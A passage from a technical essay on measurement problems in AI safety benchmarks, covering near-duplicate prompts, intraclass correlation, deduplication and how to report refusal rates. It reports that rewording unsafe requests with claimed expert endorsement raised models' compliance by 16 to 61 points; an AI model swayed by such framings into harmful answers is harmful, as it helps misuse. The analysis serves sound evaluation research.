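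A very narrow leaf category could come close to this situation. Suppose only 12 meaningfully different requests fit a leaf, and the benchmark includes six of them, chosen at random. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the clustered formula gives a half-width of about 40 points at a refusal rate of 50%. But the benchmark covers half of the possible requests, which halves the variance and reduces the half-width to about 28 points. If the leaf could hold hundreds of different requests, the reduction would be negligible.

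## What repeated prompts do to precision, category scores and rankings

How much precision a benchmark loses to repetition depends on ρ, and nobody appears to have published a value for safety prompts. Existing measurements come from school mathematics, software repair and industrial maintenance, where the loss ranges from severe to hardly noticeable. Safety prompts may behave differently, because rewording a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer.

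### Mathematics problems from the same template

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model attempt every problem 64 times, then used those answers to simulate tests of 100 problems each. The tests had the same mix of difficulty and differed only in how many templates the problems came from. Qiu measured how much the model's score varied between simulated tests and how often a 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool.

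| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, because their formula treats all 100 problems as independent. With only ten templates, such an interval would have been wrong about half the time.

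Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 for problems from the same template. 100 problems from ten templates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones by the design-effect formula. Increasing the problems per template from five to ten, with the number of templates fixed, lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The formula still underestimated the loss. It predicted that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 2.77 times the figure for 100 templates, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template test uses a large share of the limited pool of templates, so it is more precise than a test with 100 independent problems would be. The same thing happens in a leaf category that has room for only 12 different requests. Once Qiu allowed for the limited pool, the predicted ratio was 3.49.

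Resampling whole templates worked much better than the ordinary method but fell short with only ten templates, and an average AIR-Bench leaf probably has about six prompt families. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other questions and widening the ordinary interval to match, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with repeated templates. A safety benchmark evaluator could estimate ρ from other leaves, but Qiu warns that a value for one model may not suit another.

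ρ also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. When Qiu asked whether the model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts, ρ fell to about 0.28. The standard deviation still rose from 2.31 to 5.67 points as the number of templates fell from 100 to ten, and the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. The same problem could affect safety tests that check whether any of several replies is harmful, such as the one in Anthropic's Claude 2 report.

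### Coding tasks from the same repository

Qiu found a much smaller ρ, about 0.037, for tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real problems in 12 software repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn from the whole benchmark. The 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. This modest effect was largely due to some repositories having harder tasks than others.

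Near-duplicate prompts resemble problems from one mathematics template, which differ only in their numbers. Distinct prompts in the same leaf probably resemble tasks from one repository, which share a code base but may have nothing else in common. A leaf with 18 different requests about loan decisions could therefore be nearly as informative as 18 unrelated prompts, even though an embedding model would rate the loan requests as very similar.

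### 5,180 questions from 118 rules

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, built a multiple-choice test on industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers. Each rule lists the sensor readings that should trigger an alert and the repairs to consider. A program turned these rules into 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, or about 44 per rule. (The full benchmark has another 1,510 questions of a different type.)

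De Silva and colleagues estimate an average ρ of 0.896 across 30 models for questions from the same rule. This gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size between 127 and 133, only slightly more than the number of rules.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, judging by other results in the same paper. When De Silva and colleagues treated each rule as a single observation, the intervals were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. Variance grows with the square of the width, so the design effect would be about 10 and the effective sample size about 500. The results for individual rules also fit a lower ρ. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly and ρ is 0.9, its accuracy should be close to 0% or 100% on most rules, with a standard deviation of about 41 points between rules. The measured standard deviation averaged 22 points, which fits a ρ of roughly 0.25. The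 published ρ may describe the reliability of a rule's average rather than the correlation between two single questions.

An effective sample size of 500 would still mean that nine tenths of the questions added nothing to precision. The effective sample size also affects which models the benchmark can distinguish. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the strongest models available in spring 2026, scored within one point of each other when every type of equipment counted equally. De Silva and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, which rank models by how often one answers correctly where another fails. When they treated each rule as one observation, they found no significant difference between any two of the four closest models. Resampling individual questions instead made Claude appear clearly ahead of GPT-5.4, with a rating between 1711 and 1742 compared with 1678 to 1708.

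Clustering wasn't the only reason the top two models couldn't be separated. A test that treated all 5,180 questions as independent gave a *p*-value of 0.15, already above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test by rule gave 0.51.

### Do reworded safety prompts get the same reply?

The best published evidence on rewording comes from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024). Their benchmark, *SORRY-Bench*, has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 categories. They reworded every request in 20 ways, ran eight models on all the versions and measured how often each model complied.

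Some rewordings had little effect on average. Misspellings changed the compliance rate by −2 to +12 percentage points, depending on the model, and translation into French changed it by −1 to +8. Uncommon dialects, one of the two rewordings in AIR-Bench, changed it by −4 to +14 points. Claiming that experts endorsed the request, a tactic that closely resembles AIR-Bench's appeals to authority, raised compliance in all eight models, by 16 to 61 points.

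The results for five of the models show how much this matters. The last column is a plain average of the other three, roughly what a benchmark built like AIR-Bench would report:

| Model | Original request | Uncommon dialect | Expert endorsement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 22% | 68% | 35% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 14% | 79% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 25% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
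| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 45% | 62% | 47% |

Llama 3 8B complies with the original requests more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 7B do, but less often than either on average across all versions, because expert endorsements affect it less. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B also reverse order in the ranking. The rewordings therefore add information, but they also make the average depend on how many versions of each kind the designers included.

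These rates put an upper limit on how strongly the replies can be correlated. If a model complies with a share *p* of the original requests and a larger share *q* of the reworded ones, the correlation between the two sets of replies can't exceed

r_max = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

For GPT-4o, the limit is 0.74 between the original requests and the dialect versions, and only 0.22 between the original requests and the versions with an expert endorsement.

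If the rewordings in AIR-Bench affected GPT-4o to the same degree, the design effect for families of three would be at most about 1.9. The 18 prompts in an average leaf would then be worth at least nine or ten independent prompts, rather than six. The extra precision would apply only to the average over these three phrasings, because the leaf would still contain only six different requests.

A small change in the average doesn't prove that a model's replies stay the same across wordings. If misspellings caused a model to refuse 50 requests it had answered before and answer 50 it had refused, its compliance rate wouldn't change. Measuring ρ requires the reply to each version of each request. The models in these tests are also old. If a recent model refused nearly every request in every wording, its replies within each family would be almost identical, and the rewordings would add very little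 information.

### What AIR-Bench's design suggests

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) chose dialects and appeals to authority for *AIR-BENCH 2024* because earlier work had found that they make prompts more effective against safety-trained models, so they evidently expected at least some replies to change. Their main results give refusal rates by model and category but don't separate the three wordings. The public leaderboard has every prompt, reply and grade, so anyone could calculate ρ within families for each of the 22 models tested.

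The description of the scoring also supports the earlier inference about family size. A language model wrote the judge's instructions for each category after receiving all of that category's prompts, which numbered between 15 and 30. That is three times the range of 5 to 10 base prompts.

Publishing a prompt can also make it unrepresentative of its family. Once the prompt appears in training data, a model might respond better or worse to that exact wording than to paraphrases. Close copies would repeat the distortion, and a designer would need quite different phrasings to notice it, so a paraphrase may then be the most informative prompt in the family.

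### How copies shift a score

Repetition can also change the score itself. Suppose a leaf on fake reviews has 20 prompts. Eleven of them ask for a five-star review of the user's own café, and the other nine are all different. A model refuses all 11 café prompts and four of the other nine, so its refusal rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. If the café request is counted only once, the model refuses five out of ten requests, or 50%.

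The 75% figure mostly describes one scenario. If the model's developer fixed that scenario and nothing else, the leaf would seem largely solved.

There is a simple formula for the size of the shift. Let *m* be the number of prompts in a group and *s* the model's refusal rate within that group. Then

average over prompts − average over groups = Cov(m, s) / m̄

where m̄ is the average group size and the covariance is taken across groups. In the café example the covariance is 0.5 and the average group size is 2, which gives the difference of 25 percentage points. If the covariance is zero, copies don't shift the score at all, although they still reduce its precision. Equal groups always have a covariance of zero, so AIR-Bench's families of three don't give any base prompt extra weight.

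In SALAD-Bench, where most repetition is accidental, repeated prompts could well make models look safer than they are. The largest groups of near-duplicates probably consist of the most obvious questions, which developers have probably trained their models to refuse. No one seems to have tested this. SALAD-Bench's attack set is likely to make models look less safe than they are, because Li and colleagues selected prompts that drew unsafe replies.

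The same problem occurs between categories. Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts from ten older safety datasets into their 44 categories and found about three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. An overall score on those datasets would depend far more on how a model handles fraud than on how it handles self-harm. To avoid this, they gave each category in their own benchmark exactly ten base requests.

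Even when every group gets equal weight, the ranking of models can depend on how the questions are grouped. In DiagnosticIQ, air-handling units account for 58% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second, ahead of GPT-5.4, when every question counted equally (76.6% to 75.3%) and when every rule did (75.0% to 73.8%). GPT-5.4 took second place when every type of equipment counted equally (72.1% to 70.8%). None of these weightings is neutral, and safety evaluators have to make the same kind of choice.

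Kjorvezir and colleagues selected 281 of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro so that no two were too close in embedding space, which shifted the category weights. The share of mathematics questions fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, and that of biology questions rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. They don't claim that the new mix is more correct. Mathematics questions may use a narrower vocabulary, which would make distinct problems look redundant.

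### Why much smaller tests keep the same ranking

Although repetition does so much damage, evaluators can discard most of a benchmark and still get nearly the same ranking of models.

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 3,000 prompts about the misuse of science, 500 in each of six fields. A shorter version has 300 prompts, with 50 drawn at random from each field. The two versions gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.997 between the models' scores and 0.990 between their ranks.

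Studies of capability tests also find that model rankings can change little when many questions are removed. Kjorvezir and colleagues removed between 64% and 82% of the questions from four benchmarks, and the new rankings of 66 models had correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals. With much heavier pruning, the correlation fell to between 0.67 and 0.81. Wang and colleagues kept about 400 of the 10,000 questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and every model stayed within 5% of its original place. With about 50 questions, 95% of the models stayed within that range.

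The ranking barely changed when the extra prompts were removed because enough prompts remained to separate the models, and it mattered little which ones were removed. Random subsets did slightly better on average than Kjorvezir and colleagues' carefully spread-out ones, so the stable ranking does not show that repetition is harmless.

How easily a short version can reproduce the full benchmark's ranking depends on how far apart the models are. The 26 models in SoSBench's main results gave policy-violating replies to between 11% and 88% of the prompts, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. For a typical model in that group, choosing 300 of the 3,000 prompts at random adds an error of only about 2.4 points. Errors of that size would produce a correlation of about 0.996 between the short and full versions, almost exactly what Jiang, Ma and colleagues found. Since random sampling should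 give a correlation this high for such different models, the result is little evidence of whether the short test could separate two models that are three points apart.

Rankings also benefit from errors that affect all models alike. If a random subset happens to contain unusually easy prompts, every model's score rises and the order stays the same. Suppose two models' scores each have a standard deviation of τ, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the difference between the scores is

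Var(A − B) = 2τ²(1 − r)

In Qiu's test with ten templates, τ was 9.24 points. If two similar models were each tested on a different set of 100 problems, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If they were tested on the same set and *r* were 0.8, the standard deviation would be under 6 points. Qiu warns that a difference of ten points or more on such a concentrated test can be noise, most likely when each model gets its own random selection.

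Wang and colleagues' results suggest how much of the error models share. They used scores on a small subset to predict scores on a full benchmark, after fitting the prediction to other models' results. With 50 random questions, the typical error on five benchmarks was between 2.6 and 3.7 points. A plain score on 50 questions would have a standard error of 6 or 7 points for a model that gets between half and three quarters of them right. The prediction does better partly because other models' results show how hard those 50 questions are. (A prediction would also have a small error if the models' scores were all close together.)

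The SoSBench comparison also can't reveal repetition within the benchmark. If the 3,000 prompts came from only 300 requests, both versions would be samples of those requests, and their scores could agree closely even though neither covered any other requests. SoSBench's prompts do share material, since designers built them from lists of hazardous terms and a language model then rewrote them. The published 90% intervals, which extend at most 1.5 points either side, are calculated as if all 3,000 prompts were independent. They would be too narrow if models respond similarly to prompts about the same substance.

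### Why leaf scores stay imprecise

An overall score on AIR-Bench uses about 1,900 base prompts, each in three versions. Even if a model always responded the same way to all three versions, its refusal rate would have a standard error of at most about 1.1 percentage points. Refusal rates in the first published results ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet, so an error of this size would leave most of that ranking unchanged.

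A leaf with six base prompts has a standard error of up to 20 points under the same assumption. Suppose one model would refuse 80% of all possible requests in every leaf and another would refuse 60%. The overall ranking would almost certainly put them in the right order. In any single leaf, if the models' replies are independent, the order would be wrong 13% of the time and tied 19% of the time. Across 314 leaves, about 42 would put the models in the wrong order and 59 would tie them. With 18 truly different requests per leaf, the rates of wrong orders and ties would each drop to about 6%.

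SoSBench provides a small real example, with 50 prompts per field instead of 18 per leaf. Jiang, Ma and colleagues reported results from two experiments that ran OpenAI's o4-mini on the 300-prompt version without attacks. The overall rate of harmful replies was 23% in one and 25% in the other, but the rates were 20% and 36% for medicine, and 26% and 18% for physics. Both experiments used the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the differences. The settings may have differed, or the model may have answered the same prompts differently. Differences in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the overall rate but were visible in the individual fields.

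People nevertheless use leaf scores to draw conclusions about specific weaknesses. To show the value of fine categories, Zeng and colleagues point out that Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 100% of prompts about network intrusion but only 50% of those about spear phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person). Suppose the true refusal rates were equal. If each leaf had 18 independent prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. If each leaf had six families, and the model refused either all or none of the prompts in each family, the result would be six refusals out of six against three out of six, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

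Other gaps are harder to dismiss. Claude 3 Sonnet refused more than 90% of the prompts about automated decisions on insurance eligibility and fewer than 20% of those about housing eligibility. If each leaf has six families and the model refuses either all or none of the prompts in each, it refused six families in the first leaf and at most one in the second. A gap that large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. But 22 models and 314 leaves give 6,908 scores, so some pairs will differ that much by chance. An evaluator can check such a gap with newly written requests on the two subjects, but not with more rewordings of the existing ones.

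## Removing duplicates and writing more varied prompts

Repetition is easiest to deal with before the prompts are written. Deleting copies later wastes the work of writing them, and neither deletion nor a better way of averaging scores adds new requests to a fine risk category that has only a few.

### Deciding what to ask before writing

SALAD-Bench gave its model a category name and left the choice of question open. A designer can instead decide the details of each prompt before it is written. Toloka, a company that produces data for AI developers, describes this approach in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. Experts wrote 200 example prompts. The team then specified the risk category of each new prompt, who is asking, the situation behind the request and how the user frames it. To produce the prompts, the team combined language-model generation with expert checks. KoraBench, which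 covers risks to children, also starts from scenarios, with a separate set for each combination of one of its 26 risks and an age range.

The number of combinations grows quickly, but many of them can still produce the same request. For example, a cheerful café owner and an angry one may both ask for a five-star review of their own café.

SafetyFlow provides some evidence on which details matter. One of its steps rewords prompts in the voice of a random character, such as a teacher or a gambler, and in a random tone, and translates them into eight languages. Another step has a language model write new harmful text for categories with few prompts. Zhu and colleagues report the size of the final benchmark with various steps switched off, so it is possible to calculate how many of the extra prompts survived deduplication. Rewording added 9,148 prompts when the deduplication step was off, but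 only 2,078 when it was on. For newly generated text, the figures were 7,556 and 3,561. About 23% of the gain from rewording survived, compared with 47% of the gain from new text. (A later filter for easy prompts also affects these counts.)

Varying the type of request is probably more useful than varying the speaker's character. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares mathematics problems written by people with problems written by language models. Problems that ask the student to compute something made up about 49% of the human set and 81% of the model set. The average embedding similarity among the models' problems was 41 to 112% higher than among the human ones, depending on the model. For a fake-review leaf, a designer could write separate prompts asking for a finished review, a plan for posting hundreds of them, and advice on avoiding a website's checks.

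An even simpler method is to add a random word or sentence to the instruction. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) tested this on 100 requests for lists of ten items. The lists became more varied, and the most common items appeared less often. But a random word may not change the type of harm. For example, a request for a fake review of a café might only become a request for a fake review of a lighthouse.

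### Showing the model what it has already written

Fixing the details doesn't stop a model from repeating itself across conversations. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for five exam questions at a time, 200 times, without showing it the earlier ones. Of the last 250 questions, 34% were near-duplicates of one of the first 250, at a similarity threshold of 0.85. The rate was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Of the three tasks, writing exam questions is the most similar to writing prompts for a narrow risk category.

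Their remedy is to store an embedding of every accepted item and reject any new item that is too similar to one already accepted. Before each batch, they also rewrite the instruction to list the ten latest items, five items from the most crowded areas and the number of items in each category. They rotate between four ways of getting the model to write different items, such as targeting the categories with the fewest items or imposing an unusual constraint.

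The share of near-duplicates fell to zero for all three kinds of text, which was almost guaranteed because the filter rejects exactly the items that the measure counts. The rejection rate is a better measure of whether the model itself became less repetitive. For exam questions, the filter rejected 15.5% of candidates when the instruction stayed the same and 8.1% when it changed with each batch. For packaging ideas, the rate fell from 30.1% to 11.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 5.7% to 5.0% with GPT-5 mini.

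The whole procedure costs about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates, far less than paying people to check them. However, a safety benchmark should probably leave out the step in which Lingo and Chhajer ask the model how likely another model would be to produce the same idea, then discard the obvious ones. Among 1,000 packaging ideas written without any safeguards, this rule would have discarded 852, of which 826 were not near-duplicates of anything earlier. A benchmark should include an obvious request for help with spam once, because real users are likely to make it.

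### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed asking a model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. The instruction can also ask for unlikely answers only, such as those with a probability below 10%.

They also tested the suspicion that human raters' taste for the familiar makes models repetitive. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Typical here means more probable according to a raw model, one without post-training. If several answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes their probabilities as follows:

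π_trained(y) ∝ π_raw(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its original state. If γ is 2, a question that was ten times as likely as another becomes 100 times as likely.

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, recovers some of the lost variety. In a test on poems, a base model scored 45.4% for diversity. After training on human preferences, it scored 10.8% with ordinary requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time.

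SALAD-Bench already asked for lists of questions, so it is fairer to compare lists with probabilities to plain lists than to single requests. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at an average of 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities had no consistent advantage over a plain list. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers with a plain list of up to 100 items and 87.2% with probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with a plain list and 93.8% with probabilities.

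Zhang and colleagues also generated sets of 1,000 mathematics questions and trained small models on them. The models' average score on three mathematics tests was 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with probabilities. These scores suggest a real gain, but they measure how useful the questions are for training, not how many are duplicates. Long lists lowered the quality of the output, so the researchers asked for only five questions at a time.

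Of these experiments, only SafetyFlow's produced prompts for a safety benchmark. A designer who uses the methods on harmful questions should expect some repetition to remain and check for it.

### Why SALAD-Bench's filter left copies behind

Li and colleagues removed duplicates with locality-sensitive hashing, applied to embeddings from a model called Sentence-BERT. Like MinHash, this method gives each item a code that similar items are likely to share, so a program can skip most comparisons. For embeddings, a common version draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane an embedding falls on. Two embeddings at an angle θ fall on the same side with probability

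1 − θ/180°

Two prompt embeddings have an 86% chance of falling on the same side of a random plane through the origin if their cosine similarity is 0.9, and a 50% chance if it is 0. A code that records which side of several planes a prompt falls on therefore separates close pairs from unrelated ones, but it misses some close pairs by chance. Using several codes for each prompt reduces the misses.

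Li and colleagues filtered out duplicates mainly to deal with overlap between their sources, and their description gives no similarity threshold. The later survey by Zhu and colleagues still removed 26.6% of SALAD-Bench's published questions. It used a different embedding model and probably a threshold of 0.75, and it may have counted matches with other benchmarks, which SALAD-Bench's own filter could not have found. Any of these differences could explain the result even if the original filter worked correctly. Comparing the public questions only with each other, using both embedding models at several thresholds, would show how much each difference matters.

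### SafetyFlow with and without deduplication

Zhu and colleagues also tested how deletion affects a benchmark's results by switching off SafetyFlow's deduplication step. The benchmark grew from 23,446 to 46,534 prompts, and the gap in safety rate between the safest and least safe models was 27.56 points.

The right figure to compare this with is 33.37 points, from the paper's main results, where Claude 4 Sonnet scored 95.31% and GLM-Z1-32B scored 61.94%. The paper also gives 30.68 points for a benchmark of 23,446 prompts, but that test switched off a different step, which adds jailbreaks and other changes during evaluation. Comparing it with 27.56 would mix the effects of two steps. Two other pairs of tests differ only in deduplication:

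| Other steps | Prompts with deduplication | Gap | Prompts without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | 23,446 | 33.37 | 46,534 | 27.56 |
| Rewording off | 21,368 | 31.97 | 37,386 | 24.97 |
| Generation off | 19,885 | 31.13 | 38,978 | 21.84 |

Deduplication widened the gap by 6 to 9 points each time. Removing copies wouldn't change any model's average if they were spread evenly across the prompts, so the deleted prompts must have separated the models less well than the prompts that remained. If the same two models were at the extremes and each prompt counted equally, the gap on the deleted prompts would be roughly 22 points. This fits the idea that the most repeated requests are obvious ones that most models have learned to refuse, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

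A wider gap also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate score. SafetyFlow's filter for easy prompts had a much larger effect on the gap, which was only 12.68 points without it. A designer can widen the gap by dropping every prompt that all models handle well, but the score then no longer describes how models respond to typical requests.

Deletion took SafetyFlow about five of its 94 hours of computing, so the cost in machine time is small.

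### Keeping the largest set with no close pairs

Greedy deletion can keep different prompts depending on the order in which it reads them. In June 2026, Kjorvezir and colleagues tested a method that avoids this problem by considering all the prompts together. It builds a graph in which each prompt is a point and a line joins any two prompts whose embeddings are close enough. It then looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set.

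In the earlier example of three fake-review prompts, B is linked to both A and C, but A and C are not linked to each other. The largest set without links is therefore A and C, whatever order the prompts are in. The graph determines the size of this set, so the designer doesn't have to choose it in advance.

Finding the largest set is hard in general but manageable for a benchmark. With 1,000 prompts, an exact program took about 30 to 120 seconds. An approximation, which repeatedly keeps the prompt with the fewest links and removes its neighbors, took less than a second. Kjorvezir and colleagues say that benchmarks with tens of thousands of prompts may need approximate methods. For SALAD-Bench, the exact program could run on each leaf separately, though it would then miss copies in sibling leaves.

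The subsets preserve the overall ranking of models fairly well, but they change individual scores and the top five more. With the settings that Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend, the average error in a model's score was 2.7 to 4.8 points, compared with 1.5 to 3.0 points for random subsets of the same size. The selected prompts have a different mix of subjects and difficulty from the full benchmark, which probably explains much of this error. Even at the mildest threshold tested, typically only about four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

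The percentile threshold in these tests would link too many prompts in a small leaf. An average AIR-Bench leaf has 18 prompts, which make 153 pairs. If the prompts form six families of three, each built on one base prompt, only 18 pairs come from the same family. Linking the closest 20% of pairs would create about 31 links, so at least 13 would join prompts from different families. A safety benchmark needs a similarity threshold calibrated on prompts that people have labeled.

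Kjorvezir and colleagues tested the method only on capability benchmarks, and they warn that heavy pruning could remove rare cases that matter for safety. They also point out that someone could favor a particular model by choosing the settings after seeing the results, so they advise publishing the settings before testing.

### Choosing prompts by how models respond

A designer with results from many models can choose prompts by how well they tell models apart. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this for eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which describes how sharply the prompt separates models. The probability of a safe reply is

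P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information that the prompt provides about the model is a²P(1 − P). A prompt is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. For several of the benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen one at a time, each based on the model's earlier replies, were enough to recover the full score. This reduced the cost of testing by 97 to 99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports similar savings on benchmarks whose prompts vary widely in discrimination, and smaller ones elsewhere.

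These methods save money but don't remove near-duplicates. The formula treats replies as independent once the model's ability is known, so two copies of a very informative prompt both look valuable, and the program may choose both. The methods also aim to recover an overall score, and ten prompts can't cover 66 or 314 leaf categories.

A designer can combine the approaches. SSPBench Safety, a regularly updated benchmark from the Qatari research institute QCRI, favors prompts that distinguish between models and requires a minimum distance between the embeddings of the prompts it keeps.

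### Ten prompts per category

SORRY-Bench avoids much of the problem by having only ten base prompts in each of its 44 categories, few enough that one person can keep them in mind and notice when two are nearly the same. Xie and colleagues first collected 3,656 prompts from ten older datasets and sorted them into categories with GPT-4. Nine people then took about five categories each. They picked and edited suitable prompts, and wrote new ones where there weren't enough. They had written instructions to make the prompts specific and to vary their themes and lengths.

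Xie and colleagues also compared the 440 finished prompts with the older datasets. Only 26 were identical to an earlier prompt, and 75 had a Jaccard similarity (a measure of shared words) above 0.8. This comparison doesn't show how similar the 440 prompts are to each other.

The drawback is low precision, since ten independent prompts give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. But 18 prompts in families of three are even less precise when ρ is above 0.4, because by the design-effect formula they are then equivalent to fewer than ten independent prompts. Ten distinct prompts for each of AIR-Bench's 314 leaves would total 3,140, which is far fewer prompts than the benchmark has now, though probably more than the number of base prompts its designers wrote.

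SORRY-Bench keeps its 20 rewordings of each request in a separate set of 8,800 prompts, so an evaluator can measure the effect of phrasing without the rewordings changing the basic category scores.

### Averaging within families instead of deleting

An evaluator can also keep every prompt and change the average. The score for each family is the average over its prompts, and the score for the leaf is the average over its *G* families:

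leaf score = (1/G) Σ_g s̄_g

Each request then has the same weight, however many versions it has. In the earlier leaf dominated by one café request, this lowers the refusal rate from 75% to 50%, just as deleting the extra copies would.

Averaging is usually more precise than deletion because it uses more replies. For six families of three prompts and a refusal rate of 50%, the standard errors are:

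| ρ (assumed) | Keep one prompt per family | Average within families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 0.5 | 20.4 points | 16.7 points |
| 0.9 | 20.4 points | 19.7 points |

The table assumes that the model refuses all three versions equally often on average. If it doesn't, the case for averaging is stronger, because deletion makes the score depend on which version is kept. GPT-4o complied with 30% of SORRY-Bench's original requests and 90% of the versions with an expert's endorsement, so its measured compliance would be three times as high if a filter kept the endorsed versions instead of the originals.

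Averaging also does less damage than deletion when the grouping is wrong. If a similarity measure wrongly groups two different requests as copies, deletion removes one of them from the benchmark, while averaging keeps both at half the usual weight. With averaging, anyone who spots the mistake can correct the groups and recalculate the score without running the model again.

The main argument for deleting near-duplicates is that it lowers the cost of testing. Running one version of each request would cut AIR-Bench to a third of its prompts. It also makes sense to delete exact copies and trivial edits, because evaluators learn almost nothing from them about the effect of phrasing. For reworded requests, a designer can publish the full set, label each prompt to show which others make the same request, and let evaluators decide whether they can afford to run them all.

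Confidence intervals should use the same families. Each family's average counts as one observation, so the standard error is the standard deviation of the family averages divided by √G, where G is the number of families. With only six families, this is still a rough estimate.

### What to report

Kaur proposes a reporting template for safety tests that find no harmful replies, with one copy for each model and harm category. Several of its fields deal with related prompts. For an invented AIR-Bench leaf with no failures, in six families of three, they might read:

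| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What counts as one trial | A prompt |
| Number of trials | 18 |
| Harmful replies | 0 |
| Replies per prompt | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.5, estimated from other leaves |
| Effective sample size | 9 |
| 95% upper bound on failures, assuming independence | 15% |
| The same bound, adjusted for families | 25% |

The last two rows would keep readers from treating 18 clean replies as stronger evidence than they are. Most developers already have the data to fill in these fields. Kaur reviewed nine public reports on leading models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful replies and trials. None of the reports described how the trials were related.

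The template needs a small correction because it uses *m* both for the number of replies per prompt and in the formula for effective sample size, where Kaur's main text defines it as the average group size. A developer who followed the template literally would enter *m* = 1 for this leaf and get an effective sample size of 18. Adding fields for the number of families and the size of the largest one would prevent this mistake and also help when families differ in size.

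### Keeping deliberate contrasts

A similarity filter can't distinguish accidental copies from prompts made similar for a planned comparison, such as the same insult about 25 religious or ethnic groups, so it may delete all but one version.

Designers can prevent this by labeling such sets before running the filter and exempting them from deletion. They should count each set as one family in the category score and report the differences between groups separately. If the versions are in sibling leaves, as they might be for SALAD-Bench's stereotype categories, each leaf should keep its own version. The versions still need the shared label because they aren't independent in the overall score.

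### When a leaf has too few requests left

Removing duplicates can leave a narrow category almost empty. Xie and colleagues found that, after filtering and deduplication, many of their 44 categories had fewer than ten prompts left from ten older datasets. They wrote more prompts, which is the best solution if a category has room for more requests.

Otherwise, the designer can merge similar leaves or report scores only at a higher level. If AIR-Bench has 1,898 base prompts and models treat all versions of a request alike, the precision at each level is roughly:

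| AIR-Bench level | Categories | Base prompts per category | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf categories | 314 | 6 | 20 points |
| Third level | 45 | 42 | 8 points |
| Second level | 16 | 119 | 5 points |
| First level | 4 | 475 | 2 points |

Merging fine categories into their parent category makes the scores much more precise, but it can hide the weaknesses that fine categories are meant to reveal. Designers should decide on any merges before seeing the results, so that nobody can hide a poor score in one category by merging it with better ones.

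Evaluators can still publish the counts for each leaf next to the combined score. Six independent requests are too few to show that a model is safe in a category, but they can be enough to show that it is unsafe. If the model refuses none of the six, its true refusal rate for that category is below 39% with 95% confidence.
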